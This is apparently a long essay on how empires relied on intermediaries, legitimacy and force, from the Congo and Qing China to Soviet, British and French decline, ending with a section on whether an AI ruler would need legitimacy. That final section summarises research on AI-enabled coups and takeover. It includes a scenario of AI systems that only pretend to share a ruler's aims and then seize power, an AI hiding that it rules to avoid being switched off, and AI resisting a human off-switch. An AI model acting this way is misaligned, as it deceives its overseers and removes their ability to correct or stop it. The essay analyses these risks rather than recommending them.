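The Kananga results indicate that chiefs were useful because of what they knew, while the village histories and the student experiment point more to acceptance. Much of this difference comes from what the rulers asked for. In Kananga, more than nine in ten owners did not pay and the ministry rarely punished them, so collectors mainly needed to know people well enough to find the few who were willing. The agents were also Congolese and worked for a recognised government, so they did not have a foreign conqueror's difficulty in gaining acceptance.

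Soldiers can make a trader pay a toll at gunpoint, but a ruling on who owns a field is useful only if both families keep to it after the soldiers have gone, which is more likely if they accept the judge. Armed groups eventually took over many courts, but at first they tended to leave them to chiefs with a strong position in the village.

The two Congolese studies largely agree on taxation. In North Kivu a chief's power made no clear difference to whether he collected the head tax, perhaps because even a weak chief knows who lives in which house. In neighbouring South Kivu, one large militia posted soldiers at every mine to collect taxes for its headquarters but usually left household taxes to chiefs. A few soldiers can watch a mine, but they cannot easily tell which of several hundred families has money.

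Both studies also treat the use of chiefs as a stage that rulers may leave behind. In the American Economic Association's *Building state capacity with local elites* (2022), Jonathan Weigel, one of the Kananga researchers, calls it "a useful first step". Many empires never stopped relying on local elites. Rome relied on town councillors for centuries, and the British still ruled through Nigerian emirs long after they had learned a great deal about the country. An armed group that lives in the village can replace a chief with one of its own men, but an empire would have had to pay and supervise thousands of officials far from the capital.

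The difference in scale between the demands also limits the comparison. The lower Kananga tax was less than 2 per cent of an average household's income for one month, whereas Abir's quota took up most of a man's working time. Chiefs obtained more payments than agents only from owners of cheap houses. They did no better with owners of expensive houses, from whom an empire would have had more to gain. The average episode in North Kivu lasted a little over four years, about as long as the German occupation of France, so it is unclear from these episodes what happens when a foreign ruler stays for a century.

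### When a ruler can do without the chief

The distinction between information and acceptance still helps explain which intermediaries a ruler can replace. In the invented province, a check costs an outsider 20 and the chief 5, and the chief keeps 15 per cent of the 10 million in tax. Suppose in one version the chief supplies only information. In the other, people also feel a duty to pay, worth 6, because he is the one asking, and they lose it if he goes.

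| What the ruler has left | Chief supplies only information | Chief also supplies a felt duty worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the chief | 7.25 million | 8 million |
| Dismisses him and still pays 20 per check | 5 million | 5 million |
| Dismisses him after learning to check for 5 | 8.75 million | 8.75 million |

In both versions, a ruler who knows as little as before should keep the chief, but one who has learned to check as cheaply as the chief does gains by dismissing him. Checks then cost so little that the lost duty adds only 750,000 to the ruler's bill, half of what the chief's share costs him. Even real acceptance may therefore not protect an intermediary whose main job is collecting a tax that the ruler can monitor.

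The calculation changes if the dismissal makes people angry. Suppose each household would now give up 6 for the satisfaction of defying the ruler. He then has to check 40 per cent of them, which costs 2 million and leaves him with 8 million, no more than he had with a respected chief. Any greater anger, or a collective revolt, makes the dismissal a mistake. With better records he could identify who was refusing to pay, but people would be just as angry.

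A ruler who needs acceptance can try to earn it by governing well, as Hechter recommends, or rely on the backing of someone people already accept. Giving that backing can damage the local ally's own standing. The Rassemblement Congolais pour la Démocratie, one of the largest rebel movements of the Congo war of 1998–2003, governed much of the east partly through local chiefs. Most people saw it as a foreign force, and according to Henn and colleagues, chiefs who worked with it often came to be seen as traitors. Such a chief's knowledge of his village was still useful to the rebels, but his endorsement carried less weight.

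## Do empires fall because they lose legitimacy?

Historians' common claim that an empire fell because it had lost its legitimacy is circular if the main evidence for the loss is the fall itself. The Yuan dynasty came close to crushing its rebels in 1354–55. If it had succeeded, historians might now cite the same grievances to show how much discontent the dynasty could survive.

Opinion polls from before a collapse are rare, and people's later memories of when they turned against a regime are unreliable. Better evidence would come from a shock with a known date, such as a broken promise or the closing of a career path, that hit some places harder than others. If the shock helped bring the empire down, people should have deserted soon afterwards, and in the largest numbers where it hit hardest.

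It also matters who deserted the ruler. Subjects may stop believing that he has a right to govern, officials and notables may decide they would do better without him, and soldiers may refuse his orders. People often call all of this lost legitimacy, even though a notable who changes sides for a better job may not have changed his mind about anyone's right to rule.

### China closes its examinations

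On 2 September 1905 the Qing court abolished the civil service examinations. Japan had just defeated Russia, and Chinese reformers credited its victory to modern schools. Six years later a revolution brought the dynasty down.

At least 2 million men had entered each round of the lowest examination for about 30,000 places, but they could try as often as they liked. Those who passed were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and could earn a living by teaching or managing local affairs. The system that replaced the examinations favoured people who had studied abroad, which few ordinary families could afford.

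Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, used the examination quotas to test whether abolishing the examinations in 1905 encouraged revolution. The government gave each of 262 prefectures, the districts below the province, a quota of places. It based the quotas on a few standard numbers and seldom changed them, so some prefectures had far more places per head than others. Men in those prefectures lost the most from the abolition.

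Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906, and compared how recruitment changed in prefectures with high and low quotas. They found that the abolition raised a prefecture's chance of producing a recruit in a given year by 7.7 percentage points more where the quota was roughly twice as large. That is about half the average chance of 16 per cent. Prefectures with roughly twice the quota were also 5 points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, a difference of about a third of the average chance.

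The largest revolutionary group was founded in August 1905, so recruitment might have risen that autumn anyway. But quotas made no difference to who joined it in July and August, and began to matter only after the abolition. Quotas also did not predict where the Boxers, an anti-foreign peasant movement, had risen a few years earlier, which suggests that high-quota prefectures were not simply more rebellious.

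Prefectures with more places tended to be prosperous, which might have mattered more after 1905. As a check, Bai and Jia used the number of small rivers in each prefecture. Counties usually formed around small rivers and each county had its own quota, so a prefecture with many small rivers had more places for reasons unrelated to politics. Combining this check with another based on examination results before 1425 gave an effect about twice as large.

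Other explanations fit less well. Tax revenue did not fall more in high-quota provinces after the abolition, as it might have if the state had been losing control there. Students who had gone to Japan encouraged revolution in their home prefectures, but as much before 1905 as after. In the published version, Bai and Jia (2016) conclude that the pattern fits best with harm to "would-be elites", the men who had hoped to pass.

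This looks like an effect of lost careers, though lost careers are hard to separate from lost belief. A man who had spent ten years memorising the classics might join the rebels because he had less to lose, or because he thought a court that broke such an old promise no longer deserved his obedience. Bai and Jia do not try to separate calculation from frustration. Their method also cannot detect a loss of faith that was equally strong everywhere. In the invented example, such a loss would be part of the 15-point rise that both kinds of prefecture share, which drops out of the comparison. Much of the effect of China's lost wars and indemnities, the main rival explanation, would drop out too.

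Others besides the recruits helped overthrow the dynasty. The decisive rising, at Wuchang in October 1911, began among soldiers of the government's modernised army. The court recalled General Yuan Shikai to save the dynasty, but he arranged the emperor's abdication.

### One republic encourages the next

In the Soviet Union it is easier to see when opinions changed, because people conducted polls and recorded protests as the state collapsed. In *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, Beissinger (2009) draws on his study of thousands of demonstrations. He finds that when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began to allow open criticism in late 1986, hardly anyone expected the country to break up. Even in the Baltic republics, which the Soviet Union had annexed by force, most people thought Soviet rule was permanent.

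The first huge protests came in February 1988, when up to a million Armenians demonstrated in Yerevan over Karabakh, a disputed region of neighbouring Azerbaijan. That summer the Baltic movements began to demand sovereignty. They spread the idea to other republics by sharing pamphlets, advice and organisers, so that Moscow would face several revolts at once. Earlier emperors, like the ruler in the example of the ten chiefs, had relied on their provinces having few such ties. Beissinger thinks Moscow could easily have crushed the Baltic republics if they had acted alone.

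Protest then spread much as in Kuran's threshold model, with nations in place of individuals. In August 1989 up to a million people held hands across the Baltic republics to call for independence. Poles and Czechs could see that Moscow tolerated this inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had already renounced the policy of sending troops to rescue allied governments, and had indicated privately that he would not help them. That autumn communist leaders lost power in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. In December the Ukrainian nationalist movement Rukh used banners to tell Ukrainians that it was now their turn.

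Gorbachev's government had used force at least once that year. In April soldiers killed about twenty people while breaking up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. The outrage ended communist control there and made officials in Moscow doubt that the army could contain such protests.

In 1990 party officials began to change sides. Leonid Kravchuk, a propagandist who had been a bitter enemy of Rukh, began to support Ukrainian independence. Beissinger sees no reason why such men would have considered it if there had been no unrest in the other republics. Russians had the most to lose, but many of them came to think that the Soviet state was exploiting Russia too. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, officers who had spent years suppressing unrest in the republics refused to use force against Russian civilians. In December 90 per cent of Ukraine's voters chose independence.

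Resentment of foreign rule was clearly powerful once people could express it. Demonstrations with nationalist but not democratic demands drew ten times as many people as those with democratic but not nationalist ones. But support for independence grew mostly after Moscow began to loosen its control. Kuran might answer that many Balts had wanted independence all along but hidden it. Either way, discontent did little harm to the Soviet state as long as people expected the state to use force. Economic decline and the arms race also weakened the state, but the communist governments of China, Cuba and North Korea, which did not open up politics in the same way, survived similar problems.

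### Could Britain still trust its Indian soldiers?

In India, by contrast, many people had openly rejected British rule for decades. In 1922 William Vincent described an atmosphere of hostility around district officers. In August 1942 the Congress party, which led the nationalist movement, called on Britain to "quit India", and strikes, sabotage and attacks on police stations followed. *Cawthorn, Auchinleck and British Countermeasures against the Indian National Army* (Willett, 2025) reports that the government considered this the most serious challenge since the great rebellion of 1857. The government concluded that it had to treat India as "an occupied and hostile country" until the war ended.

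The British held India because the Indian Army kept obeying them, although four mutinies between 1939 and 1941 had made them worry about its loyalty. By 1945 the army was the largest volunteer force in the world. But the Japanese had formed an Indian National Army, or INA, from Indian soldiers they had captured. Some of these men joined out of nationalism, others from fear of their captors or anger at their treatment by the British.

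The Indian National Army (INA) achieved almost nothing in battle but did far more damage to British rule after the war. In late 1945 the British put three of its officers, a Hindu, a Sikh and a Muslim, on public trial at the Red Fort in Delhi, which gave Indians of all three religions a common cause. Willett argues that the authorities had made Indians angrier by keeping news of the INA from them during the war. The court convicted the officers, but Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, let them go, partly because he feared a mutiny.

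On 18 February 1946 Royal Indian Navy sailors at a signals base in Bombay began a hunger strike after their commander insulted them, and the protest spread to as many as 20,000 men on ships and shore bases. Meyer, in *The Royal Indian Navy Mutiny of 1946*, finds that most of them cared mainly about pay, food and treatment. At one barracks, the men walked out after a breakfast they described as "full of stones and husks". But their demands also included freeing the Indian National Army prisoners and withdrawing Indian troops from Indonesia. Crowds in Bombay came out in support, and almost 400 people died in two days, according to a book review in Open. Congress and its rival, the Muslim League, wanted a negotiated transfer of power and told the sailors to surrender.

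DailyO's *How Gandhi, Patel and Nehru colluded with the British*, an opinion piece, quotes the view that doubts about the loyalty of Indian forces were a "compelling" reason for Britain to leave. The naval mutiny may have hurried the British out, but it did not cause the decision to negotiate. London announced on 19 February, the day after the mutiny began, that it was sending ministers to India to negotiate the transfer of power, and Auchinleck had told his officers at New Year to prepare for a smooth change to self-rule. Britain had already promised India self-government during the war, and by 1945 it was nearly bankrupt and could hardly afford to hold the country by force.

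Most Indian soldiers obeyed their British officers until independence in August 1947, but the British had lost confidence that these soldiers would put down another revolt like the one in 1942.

### When citizens asked for equal pay

France tried to save its empire by sharing rights. In 1946 it made all its overseas subjects citizens, after African members of the assembly writing a new constitution had walked out to demand it. Cooper (2013), in *Out of Empire*, argues that the reform made the empire too expensive to keep, because Africans who were French citizens could ask for French wages and benefits. Cooper (2014), in *Citizenship between Empire and Nation*, gives the example of a postal worker in Bamako claiming the same sick leave as one in Toulouse. Caracalla's grant of citizenship in 212 had not created this problem, since Rome did not owe its citizens a wage or a pension.

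African unions used the argument well. Workers in Senegal held a general strike in 1946 to demand equal pay for equal work, and a railway strike in 1947–48 lasted up to five months. A new labour code gave wage earners a 40-hour week and paid holidays, and in 1956 private employees won the family allowances that public employees already had. That year a French minister complained that citizenship had come to mean "equality in standard of living".

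Paris responded with a law that gave each territory an elected government and its own budget. Workers who wanted higher pay now had to ask African ministers, who had only local taxes to spend. By the end of 1960 all of French West Africa was independent, divided into small states that no major African leader had wanted in 1945. Most had hoped for some kind of federation with France. Cooper warns against treating the outcome as inevitable.

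Before these claims, the colonies had cost France very little. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculates that French West Africa took 0.29 per cent of France's public spending, and only 0.05 per cent went on the region's development. It also shows that French taxpayers supplied about 2 per cent of the region's public revenue, while the salaries of French officials were a heavy burden on African taxpayers. According to a passage quoted in Opalo's *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*, these figures are averages for 1844 to 1957, so they don't show whether costs rose after the war.

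Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, provide figures for most of the empire by period:

| Cost to France, share of GDP | All colonies studied | Without Algeria and Indochina |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1919 | 0.52% | 0.18% |
| 1920–39 | 0.62% | 0.39% |
| From 1946 to independence | 3.18% | 0.69% |

The large increase after 1945 came mainly from the wars in Indochina and Algeria. In the other colonies, the total cost excluding military spending rose sevenfold, from 0.04 to 0.29 per cent of GDP. This was still a small sum for France, but a large one for the colonies. Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps (2018), in *Colonial public finances in British and French West Africa*, find that public spending per head there quadrupled between 1945 and independence.

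These figures support Cooper's claim that costs were rising, but not the idea that African claims were already ruining France. Officials probably worried more about future costs. Fewer than half of the 110 million people under the French flag lived in European France, so full equality would have more than doubled the number of people entitled to French benefits. The war in Algeria may have mattered at least as much, because it showed French officials what refusing such claims could cost.

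Portugal offered its African subjects no comparable equality and kept its colonies until the mid-1970s. From 1960 to 1974 its colonial wars cost about 3.5 per cent of GDP a year. The wars ended after Portuguese officers who were tired of fighting overthrew the government in Lisbon.

### Belief, interest and force

| | Subjects' belief | Elites' interest | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | No direct evidence of when it fell | **Failed first**, when careers closed in 1905 | Soldiers mutinied in 1911 |
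| Soviet bloc | Support for independence spread from 1988 | Officials changed sides in 1990 | **Failed first**, when Gorbachev stopped backing allied governments in 1988–89 |
| British India | **Failed first**, with open hostility by 1922 | Britain was preparing to leave by early 1946 | Most soldiers obeyed until 1947, though Britain had worried about their loyalty since the mutinies of 1939–41 |
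| French West Africa | Unions demanded the equality that France had promised | **Failed first**, when Paris tired of the claims by 1956 | No general refusal |

The Soviet entry is the most debatable, because Baltic protest was growing at the same time as Gorbachev was giving up the use of force. Gorbachev and the French ministers also fit awkwardly into a scheme about subjects, elites and soldiers, because they were rulers who decided that holding on was no longer worthwhile. Moscow never gave an order to fire in Prague, so no soldier there had to disobey one.

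India is the clearest case of subjects turning against an empire before it fell, but British rule there lasted another 25 years after Vincent's remark. The hostility eventually mattered because it meant Britain could stay only by using force, and by 1946 it would have needed Indian soldiers to do most of the fighting. In French West Africa, it is hard to find any loss of legitimacy. The unions' demands were effective because France had tied its right to rule to equal citizenship and could not openly reject them without giving up that claim.

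All four of these empires fell, which makes it easy to overestimate how dangerous their subjects' discontent was. A fair test would also include empires that survived despite being hated. Britain kept most of Ireland for seventy years after the famine. The Russian tsars put down two large Polish revolts in the nineteenth century and held Warsaw until a German army took it in 1915.

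## Would a ruler that needs no human helpers need legitimacy?

Russia held Warsaw with human soldiers, and the tsar's dynasty fell when the soldiers in Petrograd stopped obeying him. Every empire has depended on people to carry its weapons, keep its records and grow its food, and those people could refuse. Several recent works argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence.

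This argument is still about the future, because governments in 2026 need human soldiers, police and taxpayers. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, military AI at the time only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping it within the law.

### Replacing the taxpayer, the soldier and the clerk

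*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people's interests largely because they need people. It cites Levi's point that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance. States paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Rome's Italian allies fit this pattern. They had supplied Rome with soldiers, and they won citizenship after turning those soldiers against it.

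AI could weaken this need. If machines do most of the work, a government can live on the profits and loses little when its people are poor or unwilling. If AI runs the surveillance and the weapons, no soldier can refuse to fire, and the police may be able to stop a protest before it grows. If AI drafts and interprets the law, fewer officials can apply it using their own judgement. This could all happen without a coup, since each government might adopt AI because it was cheaper or because a rival had done so. Citizens could lose influence even while crime fell and public services improved.

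Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone else, so it has less reason to listen to the rest of the population. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so income without taxpayers may do less damage where institutions already restrain the government. However, AI might replace police and civil servants, which oil did not do in Norway. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

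Forethought is more concerned with a sudden seizure of power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, but developers could build AI systems that replace them and obey one person. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him. Robots would take longer to develop than the AI systems. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to below $1, but robots would also have to become much more capable.

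Such a regime might also last much longer than earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) point out that rulers struggle to keep human supporters loyal, whereas a regime could store and copy its AI supporters unchanged. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2022) list past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values. AI staff would not age, but a strong foreign rival would still endanger the regime.

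### A person ruling through AI, or an AI ruling for itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a human takeover and an AI takeover as separate dangers, and the two kinds of ruler would have different needs. Weber thought a ruler's authority over his staff had to rest on some belief in his right to command. A human ruler whose AI staff obeyed reliably could do without that belief. He would still age, and his regime would have to survive his death or postpone it. He would also depend completely on systems he might not understand.

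An AI ruling for its own ends could use copies of itself as staff and would have no natural lifespan. But its aims would be harder to guess, because a human despot has familiar motives such as vanity, fear and affection for his family.

AI systems could also replace the human ruler they serve. Forethought describes a coup leader who doesn't realize that the AI systems he relies on only pretend to share his aims. They help him take power and later take it for themselves.

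### When a check costs almost nothing

In the invented province, checking a household costs an outside ruler 20. Suppose AI can do it for 0.1 by automatically comparing payments, records and images.

| Yearly cost | A check costs 20 | A check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No felt duty, 25% of households checked | 5 million | 25,000 |
| Felt duty worth 6, 10% checked | 2 million | 10,000 |
| Saving from the felt duty | 3 million | 15,000 |
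| Every household checked | 20 million | 100,000 |

A ruler who could once afford to spend 3 million a year on fair courts to win people's loyalty would now lose money by spending more than 15,000. The local chief is no longer worth paying either, because his 15 per cent share of the tax comes to 1.5 million, sixty times the cost of the checks.

Harsh punishment also loses most of its value to the ruler. He can check everybody for 1 per cent of his revenue, and a household that is certain to be caught gains nothing by hiding money, even if being caught only means having to pay. Raising the penalty from 40 to 200 would save him only 20,000. Cheap surveillance might therefore make tax collection less violent than it was in the Congo, although people would have no more say in it.

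It would also make hated demands affordable to enforce. In the example based on the French labour draft, a ruler whose subjects felt no duty had to check 75 per cent of households. This would have cost 15 million at the old price, more than his whole revenue, but costs 75,000 at the new price. Accurate checks would help him avoid Germany's mistake in the east, where obeying the rules gave villagers little protection.

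It might also become cheaper to persuade people that the ruler is legitimate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on autocrats who manipulate information as a low-cost alternative to open repression. If AI could tailor propaganda to every household for less than 15,000 a year, the ruler might still find it worth buying. He would then have some descriptive legitimacy without governing any better.

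The figure of 0.1 is invented and leaves out the cost of building the system. Even with cheap checks, people could still flee or revolt together, and AI inspectors might mislead the ruler as human ones did. A camera that confirms an engineer came to work may not reveal that she noticed a fault and kept quiet.

### While the machines still need people

The more an AI ruler still needs human labour, the more relevant imperial history is. At first it would need many people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and repair machines. Nearly all the lessons from past empires would then apply, because workers could strike, flee or do the job badly. An AI ruling for itself would also need people to leave it switched on, so it would have a strong reason to seem acceptable or to hide that it was ruling. It might not need everyone's approval, just as Germany did not in occupied France.

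Later, AI might depend on people only in part. Suppose machines bring the ruler 90 million a year and households still pay 10 million in tax. He would lose a tenth of his revenue if every household stopped paying, but nine-tenths if the 1,000 technicians who maintain the machines walked out. He could pay each technician up to 90,000 a year to stay, which is 9,000 times what a household pays in tax.

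The bargain view fits this stage best. The ruler has to co-opt a small group of technicians with rare skills, while everyone else loses most of their power to refuse. Even the technicians would not be secure, because the ruler would have strong reason to automate their jobs. Armed groups in North Kivu took over more of the chiefs' work the longer they stayed, and an AI that observed the technicians might learn their work faster than those groups learned the chiefs'. Ordinary subjects could still hope for a foreign protector, as Balkan Christians did, but only if another state had enough power to help them.

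A ruler might not stop needing people for every task at once. Software could watch a population long before robots could farm or lay cables. The ruler would then have cheap surveillance but still need people's work, much like Liberman's conqueror of an industrial country. He would have a reason to keep people alive, and they would find it very hard to resist him.

### Why keep subjects at all?

In the last stage, AI does all the work, including guarding the ruler and building more machines. The rule of thumb for obedience is then of little use, because the ruler no longer needs the tax. Legitimacy, bargains and terror are all ways to get something from people. A ruler who wants nothing from them has to decide whether to keep supporting them, or even to let them keep their land.

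In Levi's account, a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time spares the peasants because they will pay again next year. That reason disappears if machines would earn him more from the same resources. Suppose a household pays him 10 a year, but machines using its land and electricity would earn him 15. Keeping the household costs him 5 a year, so the longer he expects to rule, the more he gains by removing it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials in this way, leaving them unable to afford necessities in a rich economy.

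The Qing destruction of the Zunghars and Nazi Germany's starvation policy in the east are partial precedents, but both regimes still depended on millions of other people, including their own soldiers. A ruler who needed nobody would be even less restrained, though he might also have less reason to fear the people he spared.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach the same problem through political philosophy. They ask whether an AI could count as a person with claims on a just society, rather than whether one might rule. They start from what the American philosopher John Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. Under these conditions, people have roughly similar powers, so no one can dominate the rest, and everyone is vulnerable to attack. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile but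 not so scarce that it breaks down.

These conditions may not hold for an AI that can copy itself and has no fixed lifespan. It would still need electricity and computers, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these needs would make it depend on people. They cite Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city, and leave open whether the same is true of AI.

They also argue that an AI could in principle have a sense of justice, though they do not think current systems have one. Such an AI might cooperate on fair terms even if it had no need to. A human ruler might likewise provide for people out of affection, religious belief or a wish for admiration, and doing so would cost him little if the machines made him rich enough. People's survival would then depend on what the ruler valued, and they could not force him to keep providing for them.

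### Would a deal suit both sides better?

A more hopeful view is that conquest is a poor way to get rich, even for the strong, because war destroys wealth and the attacker might lose. There will probably be many AI systems with different goals, and perhaps none will hold most of the power, just as no country or company does now. Each might then do better by trading under common laws than by fighting. If those laws developed out of existing ones, people could keep their property and live on their investments even after they became too weak to defend them.

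Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out the standard model behind this hope. Suppose AI and humanity are disputing resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 of that. Each side would then get 40 on average by fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

If AI grows stronger and humanity's chance of winning falls to 1 per cent, then in the same model fighting is worth 79.2 to the AI side and 0.8 to humanity, so a deal could leave people with between 0.8 and 20.8. But a much stronger side would probably win with less destruction. If the war destroyed only 1, people could expect between about 1 and 2, which might still be plenty in a very rich world. Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power, and says it has no application to "humans who step on ant-hills".

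Even well-matched sides can fail to agree, because AI abilities are hard to measure and each side may overestimate its chances. A deal also has to survive changes in power. An AI that still needed human labour would have good reason to offer people fair terms, but they would know that it could break its promise once it no longer needed them. Letting people keep an off-switch would be a hard compromise to reach, because the AI would give up power by agreeing to it.

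Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might make promises binding, for example if two countries could verify that their automated armies would keep to a treaty. This could solve the problem of broken promises, provided people secured such a commitment while they still had bargaining power.

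A peaceful economy of many AI systems would also need some form of legitimacy. Its laws would last only as long as the most powerful systems obeyed them, so acceptance by those systems could matter more than acceptance by the people living under the laws.

### Who controls the automated guards?

Rulers have often tried to create soldiers who were loyal only to them. The Ottoman janissaries were such soldiers, but they ended up overthrowing sultans. In Egypt, the Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe and trained them as slave cavalry, known as Mamluks. After a sultan died during a war in 1249, Mamluk officers took power and founded their own regime. AI guards would not want pay or positions for their sons, but training might give them aims that nobody intended.

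*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents are not loyal in any human sense. They lack the psychology that leads people to comply or to fear the consequences of disobeying. The paper adds that automation will leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. But their anger would threaten the ruler only while they could still harm him. The point about loyalty is also weaker than it looks. A ruler can depend on a lock, which has no psychology, and could depend on AI agents in the same way if training reliably made them obey. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar judge that today's language models can analyse moral questions well but are "deeply inconstant" in acting on them, which suggests that their obedience may not be dependable either.

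Replacing human officers with copies of one AI system changes the ruler's risk of betrayal. If each of 1,000 human officers has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning on the ruler in a given year, about ten will do so, and the other 990 can stop them. If 1,000 copies of one AI system share a fault that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, in most years none will turn, but when the fault appears they all will. The average number that turn each year is the same, but a ruler who relies on the copies has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

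The ruler could use two independently built systems, each able to stop the other, much as the Qing paired Manchu and Chinese officials. The chance of both failing in the same year would then be 1 in 10,000, but only if they share no flaws and do not cooperate against him.

Outsiders might also hack the guards, and Forethought counts hacking among the main routes to a coup. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that in 2026 Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found and exploited serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human guidance after the first instruction. A ruler could use a similar model to find his own weaknesses first, so his safety would depend on having better AI than his enemies.

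Developers could also build AI guards that refuse some orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The document states intentions and does not show what a model would do under pressure. A government could also train its own system without such a rule, which is one reason Forethought wants laws and contracts to require safeguards before armies deploy fully autonomous weapons.

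If the refusals proved reliable, even a ruler with no human staff would need some legitimacy, because his machines would obey only orders that met their standard of legitimate power. Whoever wrote that standard would have some of the influence that soldiers in Petrograd had in 1917.

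## Would people accept an AI as a ruler?

An AI that governed through machines might still need some technicians and other workers to cooperate willingly. No AI has governed a country, so the evidence on whether people would accept one is indirect. Most of it comes from surveys, which measure attitudes rather than obedience.

### Better than politicians, but not in charge

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, surveys people around the world about AI. In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries took part online. Over a third agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but hardly anyone wanted it to do so:

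| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Would most like an AI to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |
| Would most like a human to make those decisions for them | 8.4% |
| Would most like to decide themselves, with an AI explaining the issues | 49.7% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate | 65.8% |
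| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it is more accurate | 70.6% |

The 3.7 per cent doesn't show that people objected to AI in particular, because few wanted a human to decide for them either. They were comparing an AI with self-government, whereas a conquered people would compare it with another ruler. Two-thirds of those surveyed were under 35, and all had reliable internet access, so they may have been friendlier to AI than most people.

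Earlier rounds gave similar results. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 37 per cent of respondents thought AI could make better decisions than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58 per cent for a similar question about local representatives, which is much higher than in the other rounds.

The French trust AI assistants more than politicians and ministers, according to an Ipsos survey that Chauvin (2026) describes in *Un sondage l'affirme : les Français ont plus confiance en leur IA*, though politicians are an easy standard to beat. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, only family doctors and public research institutions were more trusted than chatbots. Agnew reports that 15.5 per cent of people distrusted chatbots, while 36.9 per cent distrusted the companies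 that make them. An AI ruling for itself might therefore start with more goodwill than a company director ruling through one. But people may trust chatbots partly because they can close them whenever they like.

General opinion of AI varies by country. In the United States, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control (Labow 2026, AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. Opinion is more favourable elsewhere, and Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel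 more positive on AI, poll finds*).

People who like AI as a product may still not want it to make decisions. In Britain, 72 per cent of respondents told YouGov in December 2025 that they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without their approval. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens and found that 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32 per cent trusted it that much to make unbiased ones.

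### Would a flawless AI be enough?

Better results might not win people over. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten European countries whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss. In all, 90.3 per cent chose the human and 9.7 per cent chose the AI. This is another measure of attitude, and people may not have believed that an AI could be flawless. Wording also matters a great deal. In 2021 the same university found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm, perhaps because the question also included a cut in the number of politicians.

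Experiments give a clearer comparison, because researchers can change who makes the decision and keep everything else the same. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an experiment that Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran in Germany in 2020. They compared reactions to decisions by humans, by an AI, and by humans with an AI's help. People consistently saw decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate, but objected less when it helped humans decide.

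In another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people read about government tasks that officials did either alone or with AI. People who read about the benefits of AI for routine work trusted the government more than those who read about officials working alone. But they did not feel more in control, and when the researchers stressed the risks of handing work to AI, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less of it. A good outcome therefore makes up for some of the distrust, at least while humans remain in charge. Neither experiment tested whether people would obey.

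### Do people obey machines they distrust?

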